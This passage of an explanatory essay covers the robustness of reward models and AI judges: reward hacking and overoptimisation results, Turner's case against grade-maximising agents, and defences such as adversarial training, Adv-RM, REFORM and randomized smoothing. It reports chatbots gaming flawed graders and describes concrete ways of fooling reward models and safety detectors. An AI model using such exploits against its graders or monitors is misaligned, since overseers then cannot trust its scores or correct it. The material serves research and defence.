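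A separate judge might do better if it saw only the claim and not the plea or the original verdict. In Ana's case, it could decide whether failing to forbid something amounts to agreeing to it. That would remove the pressure, so she would gain nothing from mentioning a lawyer. But a second model with similar training may share the first one's beliefs, and the results of Zahraei and colleagues suggest that it would then also reject some good arguments. It would also need evidence from outside the conversation to determine whether the soup was mouldy.

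There is some evidence that judges benefit from hearing both sides. *Jagged Judges* cites Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that judges gave more truthful answers when AI debaters were more persuasive. It also cites Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that models debating each other can start agreeing out of sycophancy and do worse than a single model, so an opponent helps only if it keeps disagreeing.

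Cheng and colleagues tried a simpler version, asking GPT-4o to write two opposite perspectives itself. On posts whose narrators were at fault, GPT-4o had accepted the narrator's framing 34 percentage points more often than people did, and this instruction reduced the gap to 16 points. However, a model given one person's account can still only guess at the other party's facts. In a real quarrel, getting the second account from the other person would be better.

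Hiding who is speaking should remove one source of pressure. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers labelled texts by author, and six judge models favoured texts attributed to experts, then those attributed to other people, and lastly those attributed to language models or unknown authors. *The Silent Judge* reports the same order for two models, whose explanations almost never mentioned the label. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to detect this bias, and removing the label is safer.

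But an author can still write "an expert checked this" in the text, and hiding a witness's identity can conceal a relevant fact, such as that she is the flatmate's sister. Hiding identities may also do little to improve moral verdicts, since both sides were still cleared of blame nearly as often when Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person.

Developers could also limit which verdicts argument can change. In *Jagged Judges*, disagreement among the nine models before any challenge was the best predictor of which verdicts would later change. Dutta and Moharir's two judges changed 43% of their verdicts on pairs where they had initially agreed and 75% on pairs where they had initially disagreed. If disagreement also means that a judge is more likely to be wrong, reconsidering could help most in these cases, because the required ratio of corrections to new errors is lower.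 But pressure is also most likely to change the verdict in these cases, which is a good reason to have a person decide them.

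## Training that searches for the flaws in a reward model

A reward model is also attacked by the chatbot that developers are training on its scores. Unlike people who flatter a judge or argue with it, the chatbot isn't seeking a particular verdict. Image classifiers rarely face this kind of attack, because developers don't usually train another model to make pictures that a classifier will confidently call a cat.

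Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, a training program repeatedly adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring responses. Because both methods favour any response with a high score, they search for responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones, even though nobody has told the chatbot to cheat.

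For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A chatbot can exploit this flaw without knowing about it. If a few of its responses happen to contain apologies, those score higher, and training makes apologies more common in the next batch. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained model earns its scores through such flaws instead of better work. The near-empty openers that came to dominate Zhao and colleagues' training run are another example.

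### Selecting for value and error at once

A little statistics shows how much of a high score is real. Write a response's score as its true value plus the reward model's error:

$$S = V + E$$

Suppose that V and E are independent and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with a high score probably has a high true value and a lucky error. Neither has a larger spread than the other, so on average each accounts for half of the score:

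$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

The highest-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 on average, of which about 1.8 is true value. The highest-scoring of 1,000 will score about 4.6, of which about 2.3 is true value. Choosing from more responses still helps, but the true value rises only half as much as the score. If the errors had twice the spread of the true values, it would rise only a fifth as much.

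The result is much worse if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than on a bell curve. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example, a response with a score of 5 has an expected true value of about 0.4, and one with a score of 20 has about 0.1. A very high score is a sign of a huge error, because true values almost never get that high. As selection gets stronger, the real gain shrinks towards zero.

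*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained chatbot close to the original, to limit the damage from a bad reward model. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can still earn arbitrarily high scores under that penalty while being hardly better than the original. Training under the penalty can increase true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value.

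Most judges have a maximum score, so their errors can't grow without limit, but a rare, large error can do similar damage. Suppose the scores are perfectly accurate, except that one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points. The table shows the average true value of the highest-scoring response.

| Responses to choose from | True value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
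| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 |

Among 100 responses, the phrase is usually absent, so the best response wins. Among 3,000, it appears about three times, and the winner is the best of those few. Among 10,000, about ten responses contain the phrase, so choosing between them improves the winner again. With a heavy-tailed reward model, even rarer and larger errors would start to determine the winner at that point.

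### The rise and fall of true quality

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences, then optimised a chatbot against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

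The distance d in their formulas measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, the gain in gold reward was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

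where α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly. If the peak came at 100 responses, the developer would have to choose from about 5 million before losing the whole gain. Gao and colleagues arrived at this formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

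Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true value mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which holds for the lengths it has seen, and then overrate answers that are far too long. Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true value always rises with the score. Larger proxies and more training comparisons delayed the fall. A larger chatbot didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

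The same pattern appears in methods that train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. But with an imperfect scorer, true quality can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

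### More data and newer judges

Training a reward model on more human comparisons should make it harder to exploit, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 8,192 responses to choose from. For each proxy, they used the number of responses that gave the highest gold reward, so their results apply to a developer who knows exactly when to stop. Even then, the gain in gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of that law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40%.

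A logarithm fits some of the data almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. All the preferences came from a model, so the experiment doesn't include the errors of human annotators.

Training can also find flaws in LLM judges that use written rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Sonnet's score for the answers peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

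Claude may also be wrong about some answers, so the gap between the judges doesn't measure how much hacking occurred. The diverging trends are better evidence, because a judge that is always too strict by the same amount would still give higher scores when the answers improve. The researchers suspect that the model learned easy ways to satisfy general criteria. For instance, a tidy bulleted summary makes any answer look well organised. When they scored each step on a random selection of the criteria, the stronger judge's science score late in training rose from 50% to 57%, but it still fell well below its peak.

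Training can also find flaws in perceptual models when developers use them as graders. *CriticHack* (2026) tests visual reward models, which use visual input to score how well a robot is doing. During training, the robot's success rate rose, but one kind of failure also became more common, so an overall success rate can hide reward hacking. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that, without further training, robot controllers exploited a reward learned from people by sampling many possible movements and favouring those with high scores.

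### Which flaw does training find?

A flaw in a reward model affects training only if the chatbot finds it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show how to predict before training whether it will. They studied judges that check mathematical answers, so their results are indirect evidence about value judgments. For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or "Thought process:", they measured how often the chatbot wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates exposure.

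Each training step used 256 responses. If 2% of them are brackets and the judge accepts brackets 60% of the time, the expected number of rewarded brackets is

$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.6 \approx 3.1$$

per step. A phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that makes up only 0.3% of responses, earns about 0.7 rewards per step. The bracket should spread first, although the judge has a greater weakness for the phrase.

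Chatbots of this size rarely produced such answers on their own, so the researchers planted them by adding examples to an earlier stage of training. They then ran 36 training runs with seven judges, including three control runs without planted answers. Twelve runs ended in exploitation, and in all twelve the first flaw to spread was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the flaw the judge accepted most often in six of the twelve. The judge's overall accuracy did not predict exploitation either. One judge was more accurate than the model its developers had built it from, but it was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the original was exploited in one.

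Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and gives each accepted response a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where q is the share of the eight that the judge accepted. If a bracket is the only accepted response, its weight is about 2.5. If it is one of six, its weight is about 0.5, because most of the credit goes to genuine solutions. Reward hacking is therefore most likely where a chatbot has the fewest honest ways to score.

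The three control runs showed no exploitation, which is reassuring about short runs with small models. But each run scored only 76,800 responses, and Zhao and colleagues saw openers become dominant without planting any.

### Turner's case against maximising grades

These experiments concern flaws that training happens to find. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the danger is greater when an AI agent itself searches for high grades. The agent in his example proposes plans for producing diamonds, and a grader, which could be a model or a simulated person, estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield. His argument runs roughly as follows:

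1. Any grader that people can realistically build will give some bad plans extremely high grades.
2. The agent can combine its actions in so many ways that its options include such plans. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are already 10^20 plans.
3. The more plans the agent compares, the more strongly it selects for the grader's errors, so a capable agent will find a bad plan that outscores every good one.
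4. An agent whose aim is a high grade has no reason to reject that plan.

Turner concludes that developers shouldn't build agents that aim for high grades or that pick the highest-graded of all possible plans. He doesn't favor improving the grader as a solution, because one part of the system would then be working to trick another. He estimated about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent.

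The claim that graders have exploitable flaws fits everything researchers have found in reward models and AI judges, but it isn't true of every conceivable grader. One reader pointed out that a grader could give a 1 to a single approved plan and a 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to cases where we want the agent to find good plans that we couldn't have specified ourselves. The claim that search will find the flaws can be true to different degrees. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues support it for flaws that the chatbot already samples fairly often, but they don't show how far a more intelligent agent would search.

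Turner's alternative is an agent that wants diamonds rather than high grades for its diamond plans. He compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with a child who wants to work hard. As the first child gets cleverer, he looks for ways to impress her without working, which the second child has no reason to do. Turner argues that the second child's values don't have to be robust against every possible input, because he isn't searching for inputs that exploit their flaws. Instead, his values guide which plans he considers. He may still fool himself occasionally, but he would try to avoid it, because a plan that only seems to involve hard work doesn't give him what he wants.

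Turner's argument is about what an agent aims for. He doesn't object to grading a model during training, and even suggests using rewards to teach an agent to value diamonds.

### Two objections

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, thought that Turner was really criticizing simple graders that never change. A grader that compares a plan with a billion known patterns could lose a few of them and work just as well, so graders can tolerate small flaws too. He also argued that giving an agent its own values only hides the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an agent that values diamonds as the agent understands them. If the programmer understands diamonds differently, the agent may find what it considers a brilliant way to make them, while the programmer sees an exploited loophole. After the two had talked, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and explained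 that he had meant agents whose main aim is the grade itself, not every agent that uses a grader to choose between plans.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, accepted that anyone planning to build a grade-maximising agent has to take the problem seriously. But he objected that Turner had examined the risks of only one option. The agent with its own values still has to acquire them, and if trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the agent for making them, it may come to value pictures. It would then pursue pictures as competently as Turner's first child pursues praise. Shah also thought that a grader only needs to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes.

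Turner answered that aiming for grades adds a problem. Even if the grader cares about diamonds and the agent faithfully maximises its grades, the result may not be diamonds, whereas an agent that cares about diamonds will make them even if its values are slightly off. Shah replied that the size of the gaps matters more than their number. He seems right about this, because one large error in the values that training produces could be worse than two small ones, and Turner doesn't show that the error will be small.

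Wei Dai objected that people already have values of the kind Turner describes, yet they invent destructive ideologies even without a manipulator. An AI that thought as much as a whole society might come across just as many dangerous ideas. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such inputs, but argued that an agent that tries to avoid them is much safer than one that seeks them out.

### When the helper is the weak point

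Most proposals for making an AI system safe rely on a second, helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, concluded in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that these proposals could fail if machine-learning systems remain exploitable, because the main system might exploit its helper. FAR.AI rated several proposals by the main system's ability and incentive to do this.

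| Proposal | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debates between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification, where copies of an imitator help each other with harder questions | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that audit a model but don't train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

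These ratings are subjective, but the high incentive in the first row follows from the method, since training rewards anything that raises the helper's score. An auditing tool gives the main system no such reward. But if developers change the training and try again each time a model fails the audit, they may end up selecting a model that fools the tool.

FAR.AI worried less about flaws in the main system than about flaws in the helper. A well-intentioned main system that outsiders can trick might be able to repair itself, but a flaw in the helper can give the main system the wrong intentions.

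The essay cites the board game Go as evidence that greater ability doesn't remove such flaws. Researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games by exploiting KataGo's blind spots. Go involves no value judgments, but this failure is more surprising than one in a reward model because resisting an opponent is a Go program's whole purpose. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would.

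Training on a reward model is in FAR.AI's highest risk category, but it isn't what Turner warned against, because a chatbot trained this way needn't aim for high scores. The training experiments support FAR.AI's wider concern. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots ended up answering mathematics problems with empty phrases, and the damage is the same whether or not anything inside those chatbots represents the score. Turner's distinction matters more for how a chatbot behaves later. A chatbot with a bad habit may keep repeating it, while one that aims for high scores would look for new flaws after developers had fixed the old ones.

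### The virtue neurons

A thought experiment that circulated online applies the same problem to people. Adversarial images can mislead neurons in a monkey's visual system, and the human brain may handle moral concepts much as it handles visual ones. The thought experiment imagines a superintelligent AI that arranges someone's surroundings to make the "virtue neurons" in their brain as active as possible. That person would feel surrounded by goodness, while everyone else might see nothing good there. The author concluded that making values robust is so hard that it hasn't worked even in humans. A reader suggested the opposite, that the task may be fairly easy if a machine only has to match human robustness.

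The case supports part of Turner's claim. People with exploitable neurons can live decent lives because they try to be good rather than to stimulate those neurons, and because their ordinary surroundings don't result from a search for their weak points. But sincere values don't protect them once something else starts searching for those weak points. Turner accepted that an adversary who controls what his second child sees could fool that child too, so his argument covers the plans an agent comes up with itself, but not the inputs that others send it.

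The person in the story plays the role of the helper in FAR.AI's argument. If people are exploitable too, replacing a reward model with a human judge won't remove the weakness. The story makes the attack look easier than it would be, because the AI in the story can measure neurons directly and try different surroundings without limit. A chatbot in training receives only ratings, which people give slowly. Strongly activating a person's neurons also may not change what they conclude after thinking it over.

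The author wondered whether maximising the median activity across 100 people would help by cancelling out each person's quirks. It probably would if the quirks were unrelated, since an exploit would have to work on about half the group at once. But people share some weaknesses. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, for example, a change of wording reversed the majority choice among philosophers.

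## Whether defences from vision work for reward models and judges

The two image defences that have held up best, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, both assume a limit on how much the attacker can change the image. If no colour value can change by more than 8 levels, a picture of a cat almost always still shows a cat, so the developer knows the right label for the attacked image. Text has no equivalent limit, so anyone who adapts these defences to reward models or AI judges needs another way to know that an altered text still deserves its original score.

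### Adversarial training for reward models

Tamber and colleagues rely on order instead of distance. A typo or a stray sentence shouldn't improve a response, so the altered version shouldn't outscore the original. They kept the usual training on pairs of responses and added a penalty for breaking this rule:

$$\text{penalty} = w \times \max\bigl(0,\; r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{original}}\bigr)^2$$

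Suppose a response scores 2.0. If a typo raises the score to 2.3, the penalty is 0.09w, where the weight w sets the strength of the training. If the typo lowers the score to 1.8, there is no penalty.

They applied the penalty to three kinds of change: simple edits (such as typos and repeated words), single-word swaps chosen with the model's gradients, and inserted sentences on unrelated subjects. A fourth method adapts PGD. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, which an attacker can shift slightly, like pixel values. Training shifts these numbers one step in the direction that most increases the model's error, then teaches the model to rank the responses correctly despite the shift. This is the closest copy of the image defence, but the shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any real word.

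A fifth method trains the model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The combined training uses only the first four methods.

The test used 100 prompts, each with one response that people had chosen and three that they had rejected. The attacker edited the rejected responses for up to 512 steps. The attacks included simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and natural word swaps, in which another language model suggests words that fit the context. The table gives the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The first three columns show how often an edited rejected response outscored the chosen one, and the fourth shows how often an inserted sentence raised a chosen response's score by any amount.

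| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentences | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
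| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Combined training cut the success of the first two attacks by about a third and nearly eliminated the effect of inserted sentences. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, far less than the 8.5 points that robust ImageNet models lose on average. But most editing attacks still succeeded, and natural word swaps worked almost every time.

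The attacks did become more laborious. The average number of steps rose from 98 to 276 for simple edits, from 94 to 272 for gradient-guided swaps and from 49 to 83 for natural word swaps. These averages count every failed attack as 512 steps, so part of the increase only repeats the fall in success rates. For simple edits against the combined model, the average over successful attacks alone is

$$\frac{276 - 0.373 \times 512}{0.627} \approx 136$$

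compared with about 68 for the ordinary model. So even the attacks that still worked took twice as many steps.

How strong the defence looks depends heavily on how extensively the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a model that retrieves documents for a search engine. Training on simple edits cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9% when the search ran for 128 steps with fewer candidates per step, but only from almost 100% to 78% under the full 512-step search. A longer search would probably break more of the reward models too.

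The failure against natural word swaps is partly a problem with the test. These swaps produce readable text and can change its meaning. In one example, the rejected response explains how to build a program that generates racial slurs. After 195 swaps in its last three steps, the ending warns in broken English that sharing such content is dangerous and that generating it is illegal. The first five steps are unchanged, so the response is still much worse than a refusal. But a good reward model should give some credit for the warning, and the success rate doesn't distinguish score increases that are deserved from those that are errors.

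### Protection against one attack but not another

PGD training is the standard defence for images, but it was among the weakest for reward models. Training on edits hardly helped against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences gave reward models a little protection against edits, but it made models that rank search results slightly easier to attack with edits. A developer who trains against one family of attacks therefore can't assume the model will resist another.

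Protection carried over better between different kinds of edits. When Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model on gradient-guided swaps at their highest strength, attack success rates fell to 30% for simple edits, 42% for gradient-guided swaps and 90% for natural word swaps. All three rates were lower than the combined model's, at almost the same accuracy, although inserted sentences still worked 1% of the time. The combined model was trained at medium strengths, so the strength of the training can matter as much as its variety.

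Ordinary training can also make a large difference to robustness. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons, has had no adversarial training that Tamber and colleagues know of. Its 3-billion-parameter version resisted the editing attacks about as well as their combined model, but its 8-billion-parameter version was much easier to attack, with simple edits succeeding 84% of the time. Using a larger or more accurate reward model is therefore not a reliable defence.

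The defence also has to work when the attacker is a chatbot in training. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter chatbots with ordinary and combined reward models, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers to 1,774 prompts. It chose the chatbot trained with the medium-strength combined model in 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary model in 43%. When training penalised drift from the original chatbot more strongly, the figures were 46% and 40%. The chatbots trained with combined reward models also tended to drift less.

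The gains are small but statistically significant. They probably come from robustness rather than better scoring in general, because the most heavily trained reward model produced a better chatbot than the ordinary one despite being barely more accurate on benchmarks. However, the evidence depends on another AI judge, which may have its own stylistic biases.

### Training a model to write the attacks

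The edits in these experiments start from an existing response. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a language model to write bad responses from scratch that a target reward model would score highly. Their method, Adv-RM, needs some way to tell that a response is bad, and it uses a second reward model for this. If the target scores a response r₁ and the second model scores it r₂, the attacking model earns

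$$r_1 - \lambda r_2$$

provided that r₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it earns less than any response that passes this threshold.

The weight λ, which was around 10, stops the attacker from writing good responses that the target simply scores higher than the second model does. Suppose the target and the second model give one response scores of 4 and 1, and another response scores of 1 and −1. With λ = 1, the attacker's reward is 3 for the first and 2 for the second, which favours the response that both models score as good. With λ = 10, the rewards are −6 and 11, which favours the response that the models disagree about. In a simulated test, the full method succeeded 93% of the time under a strict definition of success. Equal weights reduced this to 16%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero.

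Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. Four people compared the resulting pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them, and an attack counted as successful if they preferred the response that the attacked model had scored lower.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
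| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. The 24% in the table may mean the attack fooled the Llama judge as well. Part of the gap could also come from a stricter rule for AI judges, which had to prefer the same response whichever order the two responses appeared in.

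To defend a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each pairing an ordinary response, labelled better, with an attack, labelled worse. They retrained the model from scratch, trained a new attacker against it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Training new attackers is a harder test than reusing old examples, because each attacker learns to exploit the retrained model. But the test covers only one attack method, and Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody had tested these models against standard edits.

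Chatbots trained with the retrained reward models also kept improving for two to three times as many training steps before reward hacking set in, although the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. A developer who knew exactly when to stop would gain little, but developers rarely know that. The method takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

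### Using the reward model to find its own errors

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid training an attacker. Their method, REFORM, finds errors while a language model is writing a response:

1. Take a language model that already gives responses of the kind people prefer.
2. At each point in the response, list the tokens it is most likely to write next.
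3. Choose the one that leads to the lowest score from the reward model, while keeping the text fluent.
4. Keep the finished response if it scores below the response that people rejected.

The result should be a good response that the reward model underrates. To find bad responses that it overrates, Pathmanathan and Huang use a language model trained on reversed preferences and pick the tokens with the highest scores. Instead of a pixel limit, the method relies on the assumption that a well-trained model's responses remain good and a badly trained one's remain bad. They checked this assumption with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, but some of the new labels could still be wrong.

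They ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. The training set grew by a tenth. They then tested the retrained model on responses with padding, repeated harmful phrases, or capitalised or misspelled harmful words.

Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average. They measure robustness by how far accuracy drops after an edit, so if the improvement refers to that drop, a loss of 20 points would shrink to between 11 and 13. Capitalisation was an exception, with slightly worse results. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset has 512 test pairs, so these falls amount to three pairs and nine pairs, which could be chance.

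The test edits were fixed in advance, and no attacker searched for ones that would fool the new model. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim the model would resist every rewording. They suggest that strong guarantees would have to cover the model's internal representation of a text instead of its words.

### Training on paraphrases

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) also uses fixed edits to test whether reward models keep their rankings when the wording or format changes. It applies 28 kinds of change to an existing benchmark, from typos and extra quotation marks to paraphrases. All ten leading models tested lost accuracy, including three language models that compare two responses directly. Changing only the format of the final answer in mathematics problems could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

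Their defence is to paraphrase every response in the training data and penalise any difference between the two scores. If people rated a response s and the reward model scores it r, or r′ after paraphrasing, training minimises

$$(r - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r - r')^2$$

with α usually set to 10. The assumption is that a paraphrase means the same as the original and deserves the same score. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, so that isn't guaranteed.

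| Type of question | Ordinary model: original text | Changed text | Trained on paraphrases: original text | Changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy lost on difficult chat when the wording changed fell by about half, from 16.6 points to 8.7. However, more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text, and the rest from higher accuracy on the changed text. On safety questions, the loss shrank only because the model did worse on the original text, and its accuracy on the changed text also fell, possibly because the training data contained no safety examples. A model that ranked responses at random would lose nothing when the wording changed,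 so accuracy on the changed text is the more useful figure. It rose by 3 to 4 points in the three categories other than safety.

The benefit also extended beyond paraphrases to changes the model had never seen in training. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, paraphrase training lowered attack success by less than two points. The two studies used different models, data and training strengths, but the results most likely differ because of the attack. Wu and colleagues chose their edits without using the model under test, while Tamber and colleagues searched thousands of versions for one that raised the score.

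### Guarantees for swapped words

Randomized smoothing gives image classifiers a proven radius within which no attack can change the label. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives similar guarantees for text by counting tokens. The method applies to safety detectors, which are language models that decide whether a request is harmful.

One version hides each token with probability β, runs the detector on many copies with different tokens hidden, and averages its answers. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. In a share β^d of the copies, all d replacements are hidden, so the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the worst case it gets every other copy wrong. If the average was p before the attack, it is therefore at least

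$$p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

afterwards. Suppose the average for a harmful request is 0.99, the system blocks anything above 0.5, and the method hides 90% of the tokens. With six replacements the average is at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.52, so the system still blocks the request. With seven it could fall to 0.47, and the guarantee ends. If the method hid only half the tokens, even one replacement would be too many. A useful guarantee therefore requires a detector that can recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its words.

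Chen and colleagues also analyse a version that replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, and its guarantees are at least as strong as those from hiding tokens. With this version, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average guaranteed radius of 2.02 tokens on a standard set of harmful requests. When the attacker could change only a region at the end of the request, a detector based on Llama 3 8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens.

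Attacks alone would have made the defences look much stronger. Chen and colleagues built a strong white-box attack and ran it against chatbots with various defences. Nearly all the defences without randomness, such as added safety reminders, dropped to 0% robustness. Those that randomly altered the input still appeared 62% to 88% robust, even though the attacker could add 20 tokens. The researchers don't believe those figures, because an attacker can use 20 tokens to ask the chatbot to refuse and explain the danger, which turns a harmful request into a harmless one for the detector. They conclude that the randomness mainly made attacks harder to find, as it had in several image defences that later failed.

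The method could in principle cover a pairwise judge. The developer would hide random words in both answers and measure how often the judge still picked the first. But hiding 90% of the words would remove most of what makes one answer better than another. A reward model's score would need upper and lower limits first, because the calculation requires an output between 0 and 1.

For moral verdicts, counting changed tokens is the wrong measure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings changed a large share of the words in each story while trying to preserve the facts, so a radius of two or six tokens doesn't cover them. Yet changing "she agreed" to "she refused" replaces only one word and may reverse who is to blame. When it does, a judge with a guaranteed radius of two tokens would still have to give both stories the same verdict, and would be wrong about one of them. No radius solves both problems,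 because any radius large enough to include a full retelling also includes many stories with different facts. Arguments have the same problem, since a good reason and a specious one can differ by a single word.

Images have a milder version of this problem. Attacks on CIFAR-10 changed what some pictures showed, but those perturbations were at the edge of the permitted range. In text, even the smallest possible edit can change the meaning.

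### Several judges instead of one

Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. Adversarial images often fool many networks at once, which suggests this defence is weak in vision. It looks somewhat more promising for reward models. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred only weakly to and from the Skywork model, and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

How the developer combines the scores also matters. Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, and a trick answer 9, 0 and 0. The trick answer wins on average, by 3 to 2. If the developer subtracts the standard deviation, a measure of disagreement, from each average, the honest answer scores about 1.8 and the trick answer about −1.2. But if all three models have the same flaw and score the trick answer 9, its standard deviation is zero and it still wins.

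Bukharin and colleagues tried both rules when training chatbots, and Adv-RM did at least as well as either. They also tested when disagreement between two reward models reveals a bad response. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 for ordinary responses, but −0.70 for responses from the trained attacker. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting extreme cases, but it is a poor guide to which of two ordinary responses is better, and penalising it there adds noise. The attacker had learned to make two models disagree, however, which probably strengthens the −0.70 correlation.

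Earlier research that Bukharin and colleagues review found that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Adv-RM has the same weakness, because it can't find a bad response that both of its reward models score highly. For judges that people try to persuade, an ensemble may be most useful as a warning, since *Jagged Judges* found that disagreement predicted which verdicts would change under pressure.

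### Reasoning before the verdict

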